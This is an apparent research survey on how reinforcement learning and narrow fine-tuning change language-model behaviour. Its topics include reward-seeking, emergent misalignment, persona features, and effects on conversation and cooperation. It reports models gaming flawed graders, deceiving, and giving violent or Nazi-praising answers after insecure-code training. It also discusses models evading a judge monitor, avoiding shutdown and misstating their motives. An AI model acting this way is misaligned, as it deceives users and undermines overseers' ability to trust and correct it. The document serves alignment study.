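A large RL run combines many kinds of task, and a trait may raise the reward in some and lower it in others. The behavioural selection model is an informal account of which traits become more common overall. It treats a language model as a collection of patterns of reasoning that gain influence when they lead to actions that earn reward. How much influence a pattern gains depends on how much reward those actions earn and how readily the model used the pattern before RL.

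Coding models can earn the same reward for different reasons. One might aim to help the user, and another to get a high score. A third might have a long-term goal that it can pursue only if training leaves that goal intact. A fourth might have no general aim, only a separate habit for each kind of task. All four could write the same code in training and then behave differently in a new situation. If the grader has a flaw, however, a model that exploits it scores higher than the one that aims to help the user.

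The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to formalise part of this argument. It examines when RL favours reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. A model can also score well without thinking about reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training task.

The toy model classifies each response as reward-seeking or not. For every environment (a kind of task with its own grader), it tracks how often the AI reasons about reward and how well the AI performs with and without that reasoning. Each of these two skills improves faster the more often the AI uses it, and progress in one environment partly carries over to others.

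In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the model's main strategy if it scores higher than the ordinary method from the start, or if the two start equal but the model gets better at reward-seeking faster. Adding environments favours strategies that carry over from one to another. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 responses. If they all come from one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there on all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the model can practise each local trick on only 100 responses, but it can still practise a strategy that carries over perfectly on all 10,000.

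In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to dominate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line. A low starting share therefore offers some protection, but training on enough different environments overcomes it. The essay's simulations gave a similar result when environments varied in how similar they were and how quickly the model learned in them. That result depended on the assumptions that reward-seeking improved performance on average and carried over between environments at least as well as the ordinary skills.

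Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). TSD quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower the rate at which a model shows a trait, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. The team verified the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

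Even if varied training favours general strategies, as the toy model suggests, it need not favour reward-seeking over the others. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of checking one's work or reading instructions carefully. The same reader objected that the toy model ignores the effort of learning a skill. On a coding task, a model that reasons about its grader still has to write the program, so it might gain more from becoming a better programmer. The essay's author accepts that it is probably unrealistic to treat the two skills as unrelated, but notes that training would favour reward-seeking more easily if it could draw on ordinary skill.

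A reward-seeker might also behave well in new situations, for example by predicting what a good grader would reward there. Evidence from real models is mixed so far. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find in Olmo 3 the effect that researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had found elsewhere.

Beam's training provides a simple example of a habit carrying over from one kind of task to another. Some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and after training on them it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders to the reward for conversation, one that penalised unnecessary content and one that penalised withholding an answer, and the questions became less common. Someone who considered only one of the two kinds of task would not have predicted the problem.

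### Whether rewarding results favours reasoning about results

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the idea of selection to a whole style of reasoning. When a grader rewards only results, patterns of reasoning that achieve them well should become more common. The essay calls this consequentialist reasoning, after the ethical view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. A model that reasons this way might break a promise if that improved its chance of success. The essay warns that a capable model would also find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its final goal.

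In Beam's equation, this claim means that outcome-focused reasoning has a positive g. That seems plausible for a long task with many possible routes, such as winning a negotiation. It is less convincing for a school algebra problem, where following the rules is usually the best way to get the right result. The essay gives an argument but no measurements. Researchers could test the claim by labelling the reasoning in groups of responses and comparing the scores.

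A commenter in *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* replies that RL doesn't have to reward results alone. Developers often design rewards that way, but they can also reward the means, for example by giving credit for a good result only when principled reasoning led to it. Another proposal in the discussion is to add a score for how well the whole reasoning trace fits the developer's written principles. The commenter thinks the rest of the essay's argument still holds.

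Grading how a model completes a task changes which traits have an advantage, but only as far as the grader can detect the method used. Suppose a successful solution earns a reward of 1, and ruthless solutions succeed 90% of the time while scrupulous ones succeed 80% of the time. A developer adds a judge model that deducts 0.2 whenever it detects ruthlessness. If the judge never penalises a scrupulous solution by mistake, it must catch more than half of the ruthless ones to give scrupulousness the advantage. Even then, ruthlessness that the judge can't detect still earns an average of 0.9. Scoring a model's written reasoning might therefore teach it to write more principled reasoning without changing how it chooses its actions. Reflection monitored Beam's reasoning for signs that the model intended to cheat, but did not train directly against those signs.

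Rewards distinguish poorly between motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives the example of a business negotiation in which honest collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion can all secure the same deal. If all three earn the same reward, which one becomes a habit may depend largely on how often the model used each before RL.

The essay describes this as an opportunity for developers, who could try to influence the motives a model acts on during RL while still letting it earn high rewards. RL would then put less pressure on the model to escape their influence. But the essay also notes that a model might learn to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its actions.

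### What the models assume and cannot predict

Beam's equation can't predict the arrival of a new behaviour, because under the equation a share of zero stays at zero. It is also hard to use for a very rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand responses, a researcher who inspects 30 groups of 16 responses (480 in total) has a 62% chance of never seeing it. The researcher would then have no estimate of its advantage, even if RL was about to make it more common.

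The forecasts also use an advantage measured before RL, but that advantage shifts as the rest of the model's behaviour changes. In Geodesic's coding example, careful solutions start with an advantage of 1.9 standard deviations over everything else, and careless ones start with 1.7. If both advantages stayed fixed, the equation would predict that each kind of solution eventually makes up all responses, which is impossible. In practice, both shrink as failures become rarer. The equation is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction and early speed of a change than where it ends.

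*Physics of RL* allows skills to improve during training, but it makes other simplifications. It sorts every response into one of two classes, represents the tendency to seek reward with a single number, and adds up the effects that different environments have on one another. *Physics of RL* suggests that these assumptions would be hopelessly difficult to test on existing large training runs, and instead proposes experiments with small language models. Researchers would give reward-seeking an advantage on some tasks, raise its starting share by fine-tuning, and compare training on one environment with training on many.

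Even if researchers could reliably predict a model's behaviour, they might not know the motive behind it. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that researchers can't yet tell in advance which motive rewarding a behaviour will reinforce. One example is a proposal to make reward-seeking less likely by removing general information about graders from a model's training data. If the model still earned high rewards for following automated graders to the letter, it might not learn to associate this habit with graders in particular, because it would know less about them. It might then start to follow people's requests just as literally, with less attention to what they meant. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but nobody can currently rule it out before training.

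## Why training on one task changes behaviour on others

Example answers, like rewards, can teach a model more than the developer intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, praised Nazis and called for the eradication of humanity. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

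### The insecure-code experiment and its controls

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same code as the harmful dataset, the code alone can't explain the effect.

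The team tested the models with open questions such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 for alignment. The original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

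Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on four models and asked each one the eight questions 30 times. The table gives average alignment scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
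| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code left the scores of the two OpenAI models roughly unchanged but lowered those of the two Qwen models by 11 and 5 points. Some of the drop in the Qwen models therefore probably comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind.

### Which other data has the effect

Training on subjects other than programming can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to every question, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. The models trained on wrong answers became broadly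 misaligned, to a similar degree in every domain, and those trained on correct answers did not. Wrong mathematics answers caused about as much misalignment as bad medical advice, and both caused more than insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

Training a model on mathematics can be harmless or harmful, depending on whether the answers are right. A dataset of correct proofs and a dataset of confidently false ones had opposite effects on how the model answered someone asking for help with a hangover, even though the two datasets shared the same subject, vocabulary and layout.

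How far bad behaviour spreads seems to depend more on the type of request than on its subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained a model on bad answers from each of the twelve combinations. A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others too, but the effect was weaker when it had to critique or summarise. Some prompts are also easier to answer harmfully than others. It is easy to give bad but plausible advice about a risky investment, but hard to write a maliciously wrong summary of a mathematical passage without writing nonsense.

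Most of these datasets came from language models, and a model can pick up another model's traits even from text that seems unrelated to them. To avoid this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted ones did too, though to a lesser degree, which counts against the view that only bad answers do harm. The upvoted answers may have had this effect because forum answers can be blunt or careless about safety even when they are right, but the experiment did not test this.

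### The persona account

The most widely discussed explanation starts with pretraining. To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, a model has to represent many kinds of author and character, called personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that later training mostly selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. On this view, training a model to give a particular answer to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

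A small calculation shows why it matters whether the user asked for insecure code. Suppose the odds that an answer comes from a malicious programmer rather than a helpful one are 1 to 99. The malicious programmer would insert a security flaw half the time, and the helpful one would do so by accident 1% of the time. One insecure answer multiplies the odds by 50, to about 1 to 2, and a second raises them to about 25 to 1. But if the user asked for insecure code, either programmer would supply it, so the odds barely change. On the persona account, fine-tuning has a similar effect, though it does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

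The account also covers results that don't involve malice. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states for a time.

The persona account's prediction is less clear for honest technical work. Many kinds of character can solve an equation, including patient teachers and arrogant prodigies, so a correct solution is weak evidence of which kind of character wrote it. On this view, training on honest mathematics should change a model's character only slightly, unless the solutions are written in a distinctive style.

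### Strengthening and suppressing persona features

If personas drive the effect, researchers should be able to find them inside the model and change its behaviour by adjusting them. Wang and colleagues looked for them in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each active on only some texts. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the relevant features to form during pretraining. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each feature by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

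The strongest of the ten features is one the team calls the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm and lead to different misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature produces more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produces factual errors.

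The team chose the features for their effect under steering, so steering with them should be expected to work. It is more persuasive that the same few features worked across models fine-tuned on different subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

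Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the original Qwen2.5-14B model on identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the drop to zero may partly reflect a failure to learn from the fine-tuning at all.

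### Rival and complementary explanations

The persona account doesn't explain why a model doesn't just learn to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. A narrow change has two parts, the bad behaviour and a condition that limits it to one subject. If every training example is about money, learning the condition doesn't improve the model's performance in training.

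Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning schedules, which vary the size of the updates over time. They were looking for a narrow solution, meaning a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no clear example. In most runs, the better a model fitted its training data, the more misaligned it was on other questions. This is consistent with the persona account, since an existing villain persona would be one reason the general change happens so easily.

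Forgetting is a more serious rival explanation. Fine-tuning on any new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training, and leave something that may resemble the raw pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless misaligned and pretrained models' answers were, question by question, and found a modest correlation of about 0.3 on average. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Forgetting probably contributes to misalignment, but it can't be the main cause in that experiment, because the model had no safety training to forget.

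Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings (full endorsement or full rejection) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Secure code produced more than half the rise that insecure code did, so much of the damage again seems to come from narrow fine-tuning itself.

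One of Nadaf's measurements does not fit neatly with any of these accounts. The first training step on insecure code pushed Qwen2.5-14B towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the same code with an educational request, as the persona account predicts. But a first step on harmless chat pushed it more than either. After full training, the model's written answers also failed to match the prediction, with 1.8–5.2% misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5–8.0% in the educational runs, the reverse of the original result.

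### Where the effect is weak or hidden

That reversal is one of several signs that emergent misalignment is less uniform than the first experiment suggested. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on prompts outside the training subject. They report the change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

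so a model that deceived in 60% of its answers before and 80% after would have a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Change in share of coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 points |
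| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 points |

Model size does not explain why some models changed more than others. The two newest models changed least overall, though in Qwen3.8-27B the fine-tuning method may have affected too little of the network. Ministral, the worst affected, also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its answers that seem malicious may be mistakes. The judges score only coherent answers, so a model that often produces nonsense is scored on only part of its output.

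Averaged over these eight models, training on insecure code or on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. More detailed tests found more discrimination after training on the code and more deception after training on the mathematics, which a researcher using only the usual questions would have missed.

Mixing in ordinary examples also weakens the effect, but misalignment can still appear when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment only once 75% of the code examples were insecure, though when they trained on health advice, it was enough for 25% of the examples to be subtly wrong. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked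 it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another dataset, the only harmful examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. A model trained on it answered normally when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

The control with the legitimate purpose has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked fine on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. A good reason in the request evidently protects a model less than it appeared to in the original experiment.

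Misalignment can also look easier to repair than it is. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 35 small training steps on secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw similarly quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

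These experiments may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that when a model is fine-tuned on one subject, its activations carry signs of that subject even while it processes the first few words of unrelated web pages. The paper attributes this to overfitting, and mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the signs. Commercial models train on far more varied data, so it is unclear how closely they resemble a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad advice.

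### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the tone and attitude of example answers as well as their content. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score, which carries much less information about what kind of character it should have.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using only scores from a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. As training went on, the models became more misaligned on unrelated questions, though also less coherent. Some of their written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". These graders rewarded wrong answers on purpose, which a grader meant to teach mathematics would not do. A closer parallel to mathematics training is a flawed grader that a model learns to cheat.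 In the team's coding tests, this led to more deception but no broad misalignment.

The starting model also mattered more in RL. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, whereas fine-tuning had made models with and without safety training similarly misaligned. The team suspects that initial behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers. This is plausible because RL can reinforce only what the model already writes. A related fine-tuning experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is consistent with this. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions and trained it on those answers. When given the same instruction later, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's false answers.

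It is uncertain whether long RL runs still select among human-like characters. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that they stop doing so, because strong RL can make a model's written reasoning hard to read, and no human persona reasons like that. The post offers no data, and a model could reason strangely and still answer as a human-like character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

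RL can produce broad goals in systems that have no personas at all. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small image-processing networks to find an object in a maze, for example a red cross. Many then trained on a second object. The researchers placed 108 of these agents in mazes containing two objects, often ones they had never seen, and recorded which they reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

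P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have equal scores, the agents are equally likely to choose either one. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted on some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore learned consistent preferences about objects they never had to compare during training.

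The agents' preferences followed the most salient features of the training goal, meaning those the network picks up most readily. Shape was more salient than colour, and the cross was the most salient shape. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses therefore tended to pursue crosses of other colours, even though pursuing red things would have earned the same reward in training.

The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about new features, so reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences. For instance, an agent trained to seek crosses and then black crosses would probably learn little about black.

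Language models are far more complicated than maze agents, and nobody has run the equivalent test on one. If the same pattern holds, the effect of training a model at length on mathematics and code would depend on which features of a good solution are most salient to it and on what earlier training had taught it to value.

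## What mathematics and code training does to conversation, cooperation and refusal

Most experiments on emergent misalignment deliberately used bad training data. Ordinary training on mathematics and code mostly rewards honest work, but it can still change how a model talks to people, whether it shares with a partner and which requests it refuses.

### Conversation

It is hard to learn much by comparing a model trained with RLVR to one trained with RLHF, because they practise on different prompts (equations for one, requests for advice for the other) and different graders score them. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the grader separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, with the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific) or open-ended conversation.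 The grader was either a verifier, which checked the final answer, or a reward model.

The scores in the table are percentages. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the model's responses with another model's.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
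| No RL | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

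Training this model on mathematics with a verifier raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, from 4.3 to 29.9, though some of that gain is probably the base model learning to answer questions at all. Training on chat raised the score to 61.2 and nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500. Mathematics training kept a small lead only on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on recent AIME competitions.

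The model needed both open-ended prompts and a reward model to do well in conversation. Replacing the verifier with the reward model while still training on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that a reader would care about, so a reward model has little to reinforce. Replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts as well added another 26.9 points.

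Mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts in every run, whatever the prompts. Training on mathematics problems raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, even though the problems contained almost no programming. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. At this scale, RL seems mainly to make the model more reliable at using skills it already has.

The team also trained some models in two stages. When training on mathematics with a verifier followed training on chat, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while the Arena-Hard score barely changed (79.4 to 80.2). The reverse order produced final scores of 48.8 on AlpacaEval and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, along with the best MATH500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2. Adding mathematics training to a good conversational model may therefore reduce its conversational quality, but the measured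 loss depends on the benchmark.

The AlpacaEval gap between chat and mathematics training was nearly as wide in an 8-billion-parameter model (63.6 against 35.6, or 28 points) as in the smaller one (31 points). A second judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but still rated chat training higher, at 21.9 against 8.9. The gap also remained on Arena-Hard after scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

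Still, reward models and judge models tend to give high scores to similar things in a response, so training against one should also raise scores from the other. Neither benchmark measures values, so a model could win most of these comparisons while flattering its users or hiding its mistakes. The models were also small and answered in a single turn without reasoning at length first, unlike the agents that developers now train on code for weeks.

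### Imitating solutions compared with earning a reward

The effects outside mathematics are worse when a model learns mathematics by imitating solutions it didn't write. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in three ways. Two versions imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one with that model's long reasoning and one without it. The third wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the answer was right. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and on four tests that need little reasoning. It also shows one of those four tests, on following instructions, separately.

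| Training | Mathematics | Tests needing little reasoning | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7% | 45.7% | 69.2% |
| Imitation with long reasoning | 49.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| Imitation without long reasoning | 32.3% | 29.0% | 41.4% |
| RL | 53.8% | 53.2% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning produced the best mathematics results and did no harm elsewhere, whereas imitation reduced the model's ability to follow instructions by more than a third. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern across more than 20 released models, though those differed in many other ways. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that imitating 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered their model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8 and left its AlpacaEval score at 5.2.

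Some of the collapse may come from the format of the models' answers. The two imitating models scored 2.3% and 3.3% on a yes-or-no test of whether a given answer contains made-up information. Guessing would score far higher, so the models probably often failed to answer in the expected form. That is a real fault in an assistant, but it is different from losing the ability to recognise a false statement.

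A likely reason for the difference is that RL reinforces responses the model already writes, while imitation trains it to write like another model. The RL model's token probabilities did stay closer to the original's, and its internal activations moved less on mathematics problems. On the tests needing little reasoning, however, its activations moved almost as far as those of the model that imitated long reasoning (36.9 against 38.2 on the team's measure). The two models' scores on these tests were 32 points apart, so movement in the activations explains little of the gap.

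### Staying in character

RLVR can make a character's voice rarer if that voice goes with fewer right answers, just as it made the physics model in the earlier example blunter. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe the best a model can do under RLVR with a drift penalty. Each style's share of responses becomes proportional to

old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ]

where μ is the probability that the original model solves the problem in that style and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's responses are plain and solve 80% of problems, and the other half are childlike and solve 40%. If β is 1, the plain style's share grows to 58%. If β is 0.1, it grows to 67%. A style that never leads to a correct answer almost disappears.

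The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on school word problems and tested how consistently it kept to an assigned character.

| Training | Consistency in character | Accuracy on word problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3.19 | 83.5% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 2.53 | 75.8% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 86.1% |
| RLVR with varied characters | 3.41 | 86.4% |

Imitation again did more damage than RLVR. The drop after RLVR is small and might be due to chance. The team also compared two released models that had to solve problems as a kindergartener would. A judge model rated Llama 3.1 8B more childlike than Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of cases and less childlike in 33.0%. Qwen3-32B had gone through RLVR and Llama had not, but the comparison is weak evidence about RLVR because the models come from different companies and differ greatly in size.

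For the remedy in the last row, the team added a randomly chosen character to each training prompt and left the check on the answer unchanged. The model became better at staying in character than it had been at the start, without losing accuracy. If ordinary RLVR does reduce a model's range of voices, the narrow range of prompts seems more responsible than the checkable reward.

Developers may welcome some of the flattening, because asking a model to play an irrelevant character can make it worse at mathematics. Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28.6% to 34.0% under the least helpful of 16 characters. That steadiness would suit a tutor's pupils but not a novelist who asks for a convincing villain.

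### Cooperation in economic games

Researchers have tested cooperation mostly in games about money. In a public goods game, each player either keeps money they are given or puts it into a shared pool, which grows and is split equally among everyone. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used groups of four and doubled the pool, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. Each player does best by keeping the dollar, but all four double their money if everyone contributes.

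The study compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model played each game 100 times. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the ordinary model first, then the figure for the reasoning model.

| Models | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
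| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning models gave less in every game. Some of the drops were very large, but Claude's were small, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without long reasoning. OpenAI's o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish a player who had cheated someone else (59% versus 98%).

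Models that played selfishly earned more than their partners but left the group as a whole worse off. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a longer game of 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its written explanation was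 that without any means of enforcement, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

These comparisons can't establish that RL on mathematics teaches models to be selfish, because the ordinary and reasoning models often differ in much more than RL. Li and Shirado also got a similar effect without any training. They had GPT-4o break the decision into steps before making it, and contributions fell from 96% to 33%. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have made selfishness part of the task.

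More reasoning doesn't always lead to less sharing. In Guzman Piedrahita's game, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run in which contributions fluctuated widely.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a larger and newer study, found that reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation. It tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with thinking off and 39.3% with it on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, 36.6% against 31.0%, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. All of these models wrote some visible text while deciding, even with thinking off, whereas the highly cooperative GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's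 study decided in a single step, which might explain part of the disagreement.

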